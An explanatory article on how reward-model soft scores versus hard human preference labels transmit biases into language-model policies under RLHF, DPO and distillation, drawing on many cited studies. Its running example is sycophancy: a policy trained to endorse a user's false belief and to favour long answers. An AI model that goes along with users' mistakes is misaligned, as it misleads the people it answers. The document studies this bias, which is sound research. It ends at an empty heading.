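# Whether a reward model's soft scores pass on its biases more faithfully than hard human labels

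## What is being compared: reward models, soft scores and hard labels

A large language model first learns to continue text. Later training shapes how it answers people, and much of this training uses preferences. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better, and developers then train the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the model it starts from the reference model.

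A person's recorded choice between two answers can train the policy directly. It can also help train a reward model, a second network that learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. Those scores then train the policy. The recorded choice is a hard label, because it records which answer won but not by how much. The reward model's output is a soft score, which is either the number itself or the win probability calculated from the difference between two answers' numbers. A soft score holds more detail than a hard label, but some of that detail may be error. For example, reward models can score answers too high when they are long or flatter the user. The question is whether a policy trained on soft scores reproduces such errors more faithfully than one trained directly on people's choices.

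### One pair, two routes

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how wide it is. Answer A gives the width in fifty words and adds that nobody can see the wall from the Moon. Answer B takes three hundred words and goes along with the mistake. An annotator, someone hired to compare answers, picks B.

Both routes usually start from the same assumption about that pick, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and the chance that one beats the other depends on the difference:

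P(B beats A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the gap between two rewards, it gives 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 73 percent for a gap of 1 and 95 percent for a gap of 3. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, and a reward's absolute level has no meaning.

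The route through a reward model has two steps. First the reward model learns from the recorded choices, by minimizing the average over all pairs of this loss:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong. Each hard label records only which answer won, but training on many similar pairs also determines the size of the gap between their scores, so the resulting scores are graded. If annotators pick the answer like B in 77 of 100 similar cases, the loss is lowest when that answer scores about 1.2 higher than the other, because σ(1.2) is about 0.77.

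In the second step the policy learns to earn reward without straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. The number β is the price of moving, so a larger β means weaker optimization. The penalty has a practical purpose: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer it learned from, and a policy without a penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. This problem has an exact solution. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model,

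π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is an answer and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words: take the reference model's answers and reweight each by the exponential of its reward divided by β. The division matters a great deal. If B leads A by 1.2 points, then at β = 1 the odds of producing B over A rise by a factor of 3.3. At β = 0.5 the factor is 11, and at β = 0.1 it is about 160,000. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula gives the direction of travel.

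The direct route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around and expressed the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) equals β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In a difference between two answers the constant cancels. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

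DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)] )

Training on the label makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's. The update is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the policy learns to rank it correctly. For the pair about the Great Wall, B becomes more probable and A less. The label doesn't record why B was chosen, so training reinforces both B's length and its mistake.

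DPO therefore also contains a reward model, which is implicit in the policy. With unlimited choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and networks flexible enough to fit them, both methods produce the same policy. Any difference in the bias they pass on must come from a departure from these conditions, such as limited data or a separate reward model that generalizes differently from the policy.

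### The reward model as a teacher

The scores can also train the policy without reinforcement learning, through distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the word for training a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large network or a group of networks, the teacher. Their example is an image of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and that ratio is information which the bare label "BMW" lacks. Because such probabilities can be too small to affect training, they divided the teacher's raw scores by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities:

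probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the raw score for class i. A higher T flattens the distribution. With only two classes the formula is the sigmoid again, so a gap of 1.2 gives 77 percent at T = 1 and 65 percent at T = 2. At very high temperatures, Hinton and colleagues showed, distillation amounts to matching the raw scores themselves by squared error.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) applies the squared-error version to preferences. Its loss takes the reward model's gap between two answers, subtracts the gap in the policy's implicit reward, and squares the result. For the pair above, the policy should put B ahead of A by 1.2 points, and the loss penalizes an overshoot as much as an equal shortfall. The DPO loss on a single hard label sets no such target, because it keeps falling as the gap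 widens. Another version, which *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls preference distillation, keeps the loss for pairs but replaces the hard label with the expected preference. For the same pair, the policy then trains on "B won" with weight 0.77 and on "A won" with weight 0.23.

### Two differences that the question mixes

Setting a reward model's scores against people's choices changes two things at once. The source of the label changes from people to a model, and its form changes from hard to soft. All four combinations exist, and the Great Wall pair could carry any of these labels:

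| | Hard form: only the winner | Soft form: how strongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Source: people** | One annotator picks B, or a majority does | Three of four annotators pick B, so the label is 0.75 |
| **Source: a model** | A judge model names B as the winner | A reward model puts B ahead by 1.2 points, so the label is 0.77 |

The top left is the classic case, though a single label there often combines several annotators' judgments. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority voting as the standard way to combine them, which discards how close the vote was.

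People can supply soft labels too, if enough of them judge each pair. MultiPref, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who also marked whether the answer they preferred was significantly or only slightly better. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) define the soft label for such data as the fraction of annotators who preferred a given answer. This measure is coarse, because four votes can produce only five values. Annotators can also use a graded scale. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators rate each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most, dropped the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average to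 a whole number. These labels are graded, but the filtering and averaging remove much of the disagreement before training.

Many hard labels come from models. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets, use GPT-4 as the annotator, and Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes pairs that need no judge, because the winner is always the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the loser is the answer from one with 0.6 billion. The larger model also writes longer answers, so these pairs have a length bias even though no person or reward model scored them.

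The labels in the last cell can come from a reward model or a general language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked a language model whether answer 1 or answer 2 was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to the two digits. They repeated this with the answers in reverse order and averaged the results, because the order affects the model's preference. A typical label might be 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. They then trained a reward model on these soft labels and noted that this is a kind of distillation.

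Rounding or sampling can turn a soft label into a hard one. Rounding always picks the higher-scoring answer, here B. Sampling picks at random, choosing B 77 percent of the time and A otherwise, as one person would under the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods change the label's form but keep its source, so they isolate the effect of form better than comparing a reward model's scores with human choices does. The effect of the source is harder to isolate because a reward model has usually learned from people, so its errors combine theirs with its own.

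### Noise, bias and taste

Labels can be wrong in two ways. The first is label noise, which is random error that favours no feature of the answers, as when an annotator misreads, gets tired or clicks the wrong button. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) models it as a fixed chance that a recorded choice is flipped. Averaging labels reduces the noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with one another 72 percent of the time, and taking the most common answer of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

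Systematic bias pushes judgments in one direction, so adding annotators does not remove it. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that rate. Length here is a spurious feature, a property that goes with high reward but does not make the answer better. Another is sycophancy, or going along with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures it by taking prompts that convey a false belief and recording how often the policy endorses that belief. Sycophancy in this sense excludes mistakes the model would make without any cue from the user.

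Not every split vote fits either description. Zhang and colleagues studied pairs on which annotators disagreed, which made up 39 percent of the MultiPref dataset and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. Differences over how wordy an answer should be played a part in 38 percent of the disagreements they examined from MultiPref and 44 percent from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 percent. Much of what a training pipeline treats as noise is therefore taste, and with length in particular it can be hard to know whether a 60 percent preference is a bias or an accurate report of what people want. A factual mistake like the one about the Moon is an easier case. The Bradley–Terry model cannot record the distinction because, as Fang and colleagues observe, it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. A gap of zero may mean that everybody finds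 the answers equally good, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

### Passing a bias on, and enlarging it

Transmission is faithful when the policy depends on a feature exactly as much as its training signal does, and a bias is amplified when the policy shows it more strongly than the signal did. Suppose an answer that endorses the user's false belief beats an otherwise similar correction in 60 percent of labels, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reference model endorses such beliefs in 20 percent of its answers. By the formula for the optimal policy, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5, the same factor as in the labels, so the rate rises to 27 percent and transmission is faithful. At β = 0.1, the same labels multiply the odds by about 58 and the rate rises to 94 percent, which is amplification.

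Shapira and colleagues use "amplification" for any rise in sycophancy above the reference model's level, so even the rise from 20 to 27 percent counts. (Their β is the inverse of the one used above, so a large β in their formulas corresponds to a small one here.) Strong optimization enlarges real merits by the same exponential rule as biases, and it enlarges majority tastes too. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) describe how a policy that maximizes a single reward expresses the majority view almost exclusively.

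### Three views

One view is that a reward model's soft scores are a better guide to what people prefer than individual human choices, because the choices are noisy and the model averages over many of them. Another is that a student trained to match a teacher's scores also learns the teacher's errors, including errors that no annotator made. A third is that the bias comes from the human choices and grows with stronger optimization, and that the form of the label matters less.

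## First view: soft scores correct noisy human labels

The argument for soft scores comes from distillation in image and speech recognition. "Dark knowledge" is the usual name for the information a teacher's probabilities add to plain labels, much of which lies in the probabilities of the wrong classes. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015), a paper on compressing many models into one, credits the term to Hinton and colleagues and describes it as information hidden inside the teacher that distillation can pass to a student.

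### What a teacher's probabilities add

Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by training a small network, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher's small probabilities show, for example, which 2s look like 3s. The student made 146 errors on the test set when trained on plain labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the teacher gave "3" on images of other digits. After they raised a single constant that governs how readily the student answers "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set.

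A speech experiment shows how much data soft labels can save. A model trained with hard labels on 3 percent of the data classified 44.5 percent of short sound frames correctly. With soft labels for the same 3 percent, it reached 57.0 percent, close to the 58.9 percent achieved with hard labels on the full dataset. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of soft labels, because the teacher model that produced them had trained on all the data, so its probabilities also carried information from the other 97 percent. But a reward model can have the same advantage when it has trained on many more comparisons than the policy will see.

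A preference pair has only two outcomes, so most of this extra information disappears, and the teacher can add only one number, the margin by which one answer leads. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, argue that the information about how a teacher generalizes grows in proportion to the number of classes, which makes distillation with two classes inefficient. They merged the ten categories of an image dataset into two groups of five. A student trained on hard two-way labels sorted 89.1 percent of images into the right group, and soft two-way labels raised this to 90.1 percent. Hard labels for the original ten categories gave 91.3 percent on the same two-way task. Soft two-way labels therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by merging the categories.

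Soft scores regain some of their extra information when a reward model scores many answers to one prompt. Suppose it scores a third reply to the Great Wall question, a recipe for soup, and gives B 1.2 points, A 0 and the recipe −6. Hard labels would record that B beats A and A beats the recipe, and they would be the same if the recipe had scored −0.1. The scores also show that A is much closer to B than the recipe is. With ten answers, ten scores give the margins for all 45 pairs.

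### Why a probability is a better target than one vote

In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) explain the benefit of soft labels in terms of noise, without appealing to hidden knowledge. Their explanation works as well for two outcomes as for a thousand.

Let p be the true probability that a person picks B over A, here 0.77, and let m be the reward gap that the student currently gives the pair. The student's loss is −log σ(m) if the label names B and −log σ(−m) if it names A. A soft label equal to p always gives the weighted average of the two:

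soft loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

A sampled label gives one loss or the other at random, with chances p and 1 − p. The average is the same, so with unlimited data both labels lead to the same student. But the two losses differ by exactly m, so the sampled version scatters around the average with

extra variance = p(1 − p) × m²

At p = 0.77 and m = 1.2, the loss from a single vote has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise is almost as large as the signal.

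Menon and colleagues prove, for any number of classes, that training loss computed from true probabilities never varies more from sample to sample than loss computed from sampled labels. It varies less unless every label is certain or the model's loss is the same whichever label comes up. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that this follows directly from the law of total variance, which splits variation into a part between cases and a part within each case. Soft labels remove the second part. The same paper objects that a steadier loss does not by itself explain why the student becomes more accurate. Menon and colleagues offer a bound on the student's error that tightens as the variance falls, and a simulation with known true probabilities. With few examples, students trained on those probabilities were clearly more accurate than students trained on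 sampled labels, and the advantage narrowed as the training set grew from 5 examples to 500.

The noise also affects individual updates. The slope of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) minus the label. Once the student has reached the right gap of 1.2, a soft label of 0.77 gives a slope of zero, so the pair no longer changes the student. A sampled label gives a slope of −0.23 about three times in four and +0.77 the rest of the time, so the student keeps moving around the solution. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) analyse this effect in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches. If the student is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, training on them removes the term for this noise from the convergence bound and doubles the range of step sizes for which convergence is guaranteed.

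### A good teacher is a calibrated one

No real teacher outputs the true probabilities, so the question is how much its mistakes cost. Menon and colleagues bound the average squared distance between the student's training loss, measured on N examples, and the loss that it ought to minimize:

squared distance ≤ (variance of the soft loss) / N + constant × (average error of the teacher's probabilities)²

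More examples shrink the noise term. They do nothing to the teacher's error, which sets a floor.

Suppose the student could estimate p either from n recorded choices on pairs like the one about the Great Wall or by taking the teacher's figure. The choices give an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, while a teacher that is off by five percentage points has a squared error of 0.0025 however large n is. The two errors are equal at about 71 choices, or about 18 if the teacher is off by ten points. Networks pool evidence across similar pairs, so even with one label per pair, a student can learn from many choices that involve the same feature. A dataset of tens of thousands of comparisons contains far more than 71 that bear on length, but perhaps only a handful that bear on what is visible from the Moon. By this arithmetic, soft scores should help most with rare distinctions and least with common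 surface features, for which hard labels are already plentiful.

The teacher's own error has two parts, statistical bias and variance. Bias is how far its predictions are off on average, over all the training sets it might have had, and variance is how much they change from one training set to another. A more complex teacher usually has less bias and more variance. Menon and colleagues distilled decision trees of depth four to eight into a student tree of depth four. The teacher of depth six produced the best student because its total error was smallest, although deeper teachers had less bias.

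The most accurate teacher may not be the best one, because accuracy only requires giving the right class the highest probability. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, Menon and colleagues trained teacher networks of 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. Deeper networks also differ in other ways, so the researchers' simulation is a cleaner test. It distorted the true probabilities without changing which class was most likely, so every teacher was equally accurate. The student did best with the undistorted teacher and lost accuracy when the probabilities were distorted in either direction.

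This matters for reward models because developers often compare them by accuracy, meaning how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged, but it raises B's chance of winning from 77 to 92 percent and has the same effect on the policy's training objective as halving β. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason to look beyond accuracy. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a policy tends to produce, the policy improves slowly, even if the ranking is perfect. Because policies tend to produce different answers, the best reward model for training one may not be the best for another.

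The student needs a calibrated teacher, so that when the teacher gives an answer a 77 percent chance of winning, that answer wins about 77 percent of the time. Large networks are often overconfident, which is partly why Hinton's temperature helps. When Menon and colleagues varied the temperature of one teacher, its probabilities were closest to the test labels at T = 2 and the student was most accurate at T = 3. A calibrated teacher can still give the wrong probabilities for individual pairs, because errors such as overrating long answers and underrating short ones can cancel in the average.

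To get better-calibrated teachers, Morad and colleagues used Bayesian networks, which treat the weights as uncertain and average the predictions from several random draws of them. In all twelve teacher-student combinations they tested on CIFAR-100, students of Bayesian teachers were more accurate than students of ordinary teachers, by up to 4.27 percentage points. In the combination with the largest gain, the Bayesian teacher itself was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one. A method that needs less computation, converting a trained network into a Bayesian one, made every teacher slightly less accurate but still improved the student in eleven of the twelve combinations.

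In their theory, an imperfect teacher whose errors are random and average out to zero helps on a preference pair when the variance of its error is smaller than p(1 − p), the variance of a sampled label. A noisy reward model is therefore most useful on pairs that divide people about evenly, where its error can have a standard deviation of up to about 50 percentage points. The limit falls to about 10 points on pairs that 99 percent of people judge the same way.

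*Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2021) finds the same trade-off within a single dataset. The researchers measured, for each training image, whether the soft label's main effect was to reduce variance while adding bias. This was true of 15,000 to 18,000 images with an ordinary teacher, and about 25,000 with a teacher trained on artificially softened labels. The second teacher was more accurate, but its students were worse at every temperature tested. Dropping these images also hurt, so the researchers gave them less weight. They assumed, but did not prove, that soft labels lower the overall variance. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) derives a limit on the reduction. A teacher's signal shifts the average direction of each update, and the variance vanishes completely only after that shift is corrected.

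How much to trust the teacher is then a practical choice. In their survey *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the teacher as prior information. They show that the usual distillation loss, which mixes hard and soft labels, follows from this view. The weight on the soft label then works like a number of extra votes. If one annotator picks A while the teacher gives B 77 percent, and the teacher counts as four votes, the combined label gives B 62 percent. By the calculation above, a teacher that is off by five points should count as about 71 votes. Fang, Lu and colleagues argue against using a single weight for all inputs, since a teacher may be reliable on some and poor on others.

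Menon and colleagues' bound also assumes that the teacher and student learn from separate examples. If a reward model has memorized the labels it later rescores, its soft scores repeat the noise they were supposed to remove. To avoid this, *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) proposes cross-fitting, which means splitting the data and labeling each part with a teacher trained on the others.

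### From image classes to preferences

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, apply the argument to preference data. Ordinal feedback means labels on a graded scale, such as "slightly better", which they convert into numbers between 0 and 1. Their guideline for annotators would define "slightly better" as meaning that 75 percent of the population prefers that answer. The theory needs one assumption, that the labels for a pair average out to the population's true preference. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people's guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than its actual weight.

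Under this assumption, a label of 0.75 is the average of many yes-or-no votes, three quarters of which are yes. Replacing the votes with their average removes their random variation without changing the expected loss. Liu and colleagues describe the gain using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. This complexity is lowest for exact probabilities, at least as high for graded labels, and highest for binary ones. The result applies to both reward models and DPO.

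Their experiment is especially useful because it changes the form of the label but keeps the source the same. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied a win probability for each pair in a public dataset. The researchers trained small reward models on that probability, on versions of it with five or three levels, or on a winner sampled from it. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the small models ranked correctly, averaged over five runs. "Familiar" pairs come from the same dataset, and "new" pairs come from RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

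| Label | Llama 1B, familiar | Llama 1B, new | Gemma 2B, familiar | Gemma 2B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Sampled winner | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

On familiar pairs, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On new pairs, exact probabilities beat sampled winners by about five points, and three levels are enough to get most of that gain. This is good evidence that the form of the label matters when the teacher is good. But this teacher led the RewardBench ranking at the time, so students that copied it closely were bound to do well on that benchmark. The students were also reward models, not policies.

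Softness alone does not explain such gains. A simpler way to soften labels is to assume that, say, one in ten is wrong and train on every recorded winner with a label of 0.9. This method, cDPO, adds no information about which labels are doubtful. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes it as a way to limit the damage from wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared cDPO with ordinary DPO in 21 combinations of model and benchmark. In 18 of them, cDPO won fewer than half of the head-to-head comparisons.

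Cho and colleagues get that information from the policy itself. Their method uses the margin that the partly trained policy gives each pair to judge whether the label is probably correct, reversed or a tie. It then reinforces the label, reverses it or keeps the margin small. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5 percent for the next-best method. So preference labels do contain noise, and some of it can be corrected without a separate reward model.

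A reward model also doesn't remove one effect of label noise. If annotators click the wrong button in 10 percent of cases, a true preference of 77 percent appears in the data as 72 percent, and averaging over more labels only gives a better estimate of 72 percent. The noise keeps the answers in the same order but shrinks all the gaps between their scores, which affects the policy much as a larger β would.

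### What DPO does with one label per pair

Fisch and colleagues show that DPO can go wrong even if every label is correct, so noise is only part of the case against hard labels. The DPO loss on a hard label keeps falling as the policy's margin grows, so only conflicting votes can limit the margin. If a hundred people had judged the pair and 23 had picked A, the best-fitting margin would be 1.2. With only one vote, for B, the observed frequency of B is 100 percent and the best-fitting margin is infinite.

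The margin depends only on ratios of probabilities, so DPO can assign a lower loss to a policy that almost never gives the answer people chose than to one that often does. Suppose people chose B over A, the reference model gives both the same small probability, and β is 0.1. A policy that produces B half the time and A once in a million has a margin of 1.3 and a loss of 0.24. A policy that produces B once in a billion and A once in 10³⁰, and spends the rest of its probability on text that nobody compared, has a margin of 4.8 and a loss of 0.008.

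Fisch and colleagues prove this for a dataset in which each answer appears in only one pair and the policy can set the probability of every answer freely. A policy then reaches the minimum of the loss whenever the probability of all the losing answers goes to zero and each winning answer keeps some probability, however small. The value of β can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change the result. The assumptions are idealized, though most preference datasets do have only one or a few labels per pair, and policies have billions of parameters. In a toy model that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues also show that training pushes down a ceiling on the preferred answer's probability and moves the probability to strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the winner from the loser. The effect is worst when the two answers are similar.

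With a finite score, the loss stops rewarding a wider margin once the margin matches the score. If the reward model scores B 1.2 higher, the squared-error loss is 0.01 for the policy that usually produces B and about 13 for the one that almost never does, so the loss now ranks the two policies correctly. A soft label of 0.77 in the DPO loss stops the margin at the same point. Fisch and colleagues report that distillation also performed better than DPO when the training data had a length bias.

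Matching the gap on one pair, however, fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities, so both could still fall. The proof that distillation recovers the intended policy also requires scored pairs that cover every possible answer. No dataset does that, but a reward model can score as many new pairs as developers want, which annotators cannot. The reward model also learns from the same single votes, through a loss of the same shape, so its gaps could grow too. Developers keep them finite by stopping training early or penalizing large scores, but this does not ensure that the gaps are calibrated.

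### Which errors the averaging removes

These results make different assumptions about the teacher's errors. Morad and colleagues assume they are random and average zero. Liu and colleagues assume they cancel over repeated training runs, but acknowledge that a trained teacher's outputs are generally biased toward the labels it was trained on. The bound in Menon and colleagues allows any error but includes a penalty for the full error, which more data does not reduce.

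The "true" probability in these theories is also only how often people choose an answer, so even a perfect teacher keeps any bias the annotators share.

The effect of the reward model's own errors depends on whether they correlate with a feature of the answers. If it misjudges gaps by half a point in either direction, regardless of length, the errors largely cancel when a policy learns from thousands of pairs how much length should count. If it instead adds half a point to the longer answer each time, B's lead over A becomes 1.7, its soft label rises from 0.77 to 0.85, and every other pair of a long and a short answer shifts the same way. The individual errors are no larger than before, but more data now only makes the policy's estimate of the wrong gap more precise. The case for soft scores therefore holds if the reward model's errors are small or unrelated to the features that the policy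 might pick up.

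## Second view: soft scores copy the teacher's errors

Soft labels reduce variance, but a student that learns to match them also learns the teacher's errors. Most of the evidence comes from classification, because each example has a known right answer and researchers can check which of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats.

### Better averages, worse small groups

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, asked whether distillation helps every part of a dataset equally. They trained a 34-layer classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and distilled it into a student of the same design. Compared with an identical network trained on the correct labels alone, the student's average accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher, but its accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower. The worst classes lost between 0.4 and 3.8 points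 in all six combinations of teacher and student size.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, distillation raised the worst class by 3.3 points. The researchers then removed training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation still raised the average by 2.2 points, but the worst class lost 1.5. Rarity alone doesn't explain the loss, because even the worst class gained in a ten-class dataset thinned the same way.

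The researchers traced the harm to confident mistakes by the teacher. They sorted the classes of the thinned CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups. The pattern also appeared in census data. When the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

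A reward model's average accuracy can hide the same problem. If one prompt in fifty conveys a false belief, a reward model that misranks the responses to all of those prompts can still be 98 percent accurate overall.

Lukasik and colleagues' remedy is to trust the teacher less where it is unreliable. They set aside some labelled images, measured the teacher's predictions on them, and gave each class its own weight:

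weight on the teacher = average probability of the right class − average probability of each wrong class

A negative result counts as zero. With 100 classes, a teacher that gives the right class an average probability of 80 percent gets a weight of about 0.8, and one that gives it 5 percent gets about 0.04. The correct labels supply the rest of the training signal. The table shows the percentage of test images that students classified correctly.

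| | Correct labels only | Ordinary distillation | Weighted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinned CIFAR-100, all classes | 43.2 | 45.4 | 48.6 |
| Thinned CIFAR-100, ten worst | 2.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet, ten worst | 23.6 | 22.0 | 23.2 |

The weights have to match the classes. Shuffling them at random on the full CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 56.6 to 53.1 percent. The method also did not improve accuracy on the hundred worst classes in a thinned version of ImageNet.

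Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied spurious features directly. They used datasets with a shortcut that usually works, such as bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear over water, and measured the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on cases where the shortcut fails. The gap was 2.2 points wider, on average, for distilled students than for models of the same size trained without a teacher. This was mainly because the students did better on ordinary data, mostly in cases where the shortcut works, while their accuracy on the hard cases hardly changed. Larger teachers did not reliably produce more robust students, but better training data for both teacher and student cut the 2.2-point difference to 0.5.

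### Traits that the training data do not show

A student can also pick up weaknesses that never appear in its training examples. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested this with adversarial images, which are photographs altered almost invisibly so that a particular network misclassifies them. They used the teacher's weights to alter 5,000 test images and kept the roughly 85 percent that fooled the teacher. These images fooled an independently trained student 44.2 percent of the time, since networks trained on the same photographs share many weaknesses. The same images fooled distilled students 48 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the distillation method.

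The increase is modest, but a control links it to the teacher. In another teacher-student pair, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often, so distillation had not made the students easier to fool in general. The effect was larger in some experiments on CIFAR-100, where matching the teacher's probabilities raised one student's rate from 31 to 49 percent. It disappeared when the teacher was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and the student was a convolutional network, an older design for images.

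Soft labels can also pass on useful traits. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to ignore changes of colour, and it gave the same answer before and after such a change 92.5 percent of the time. A student trained without the teacher did so 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.1 percent for a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unaltered photographs. Soft labels made by adding random noise to the correct label, without a teacher, helped only slightly. The student had therefore learned something specific to the teacher. This resembles subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that contain no reference to it.

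Their last example is a social bias. When a student trained without a teacher on a suitably balanced dataset, it classified the gender of faces about equally well across seven racial groups. The teacher, trained on a different mix of faces, was more accurate overall but weaker on one group. After distillation on the same dataset the student had used alone, the student improved overall but gained less on that group.

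### Why scores reveal more than winners do

Ojha and colleagues explain these results with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant. A hard label shows only whether the total is positive or negative, and many sets of weights can give the right sign for every training example. A score gives the total itself. With m features, m + 1 suitably varied scores determine every weight and the constant, so the student matches the teacher on every input, including those nobody scored.

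The same algebra applies to a simple reward model. Suppose it adds L points for every hundred words and S points for going along with a user's mistake. In the Great Wall pair, B is 250 words longer than A, repeats the mistake and leads by 1.2 points:

2.5L + S = 1.2

In a second pair, both answers are accurate, and the one that is 200 words longer scores 0.8 points higher, so 2L = 0.8. Together the equations give L = 0.4 and S = 0.2. These two scores are enough for the student to learn the reward model's sycophancy exactly, as 0.2 points for agreement. Hard labels for the same pairs would show only that 2.5L + S and 2L are positive, which would also be true if the reward model gave no points for agreement.

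In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested how much soft labels can pass on, using data with no pattern to learn. They gave random inputs random labels, let a teacher memorize them, and trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for only part of the set. A student trained on hard labels could do no better than chance on the rest. In one experiment, the teacher was a linear model with 1,600 features and a single output score, trained on about 2,000 examples. A student given the teacher's scores for 80 percent of the examples recovered at least 99 percent of the remaining labels. As the algebra predicts, full recovery became possible once the student had about as many scores as the teacher had features.

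The effect also appeared in GPT-2, an early language model. The teacher memorized 6,000 strings of three random numbers, with each string randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20, 50 and 80 percent of the strings correctly classified 21, 52 and 65 percent of the rest, respectively. Chance accuracy was 0.1 percent. Each soft label held 1,000 probabilities, while a reward model gives one number per answer, so the linear experiment is closer to a reward model.

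### Shared mistakes and shared right answers

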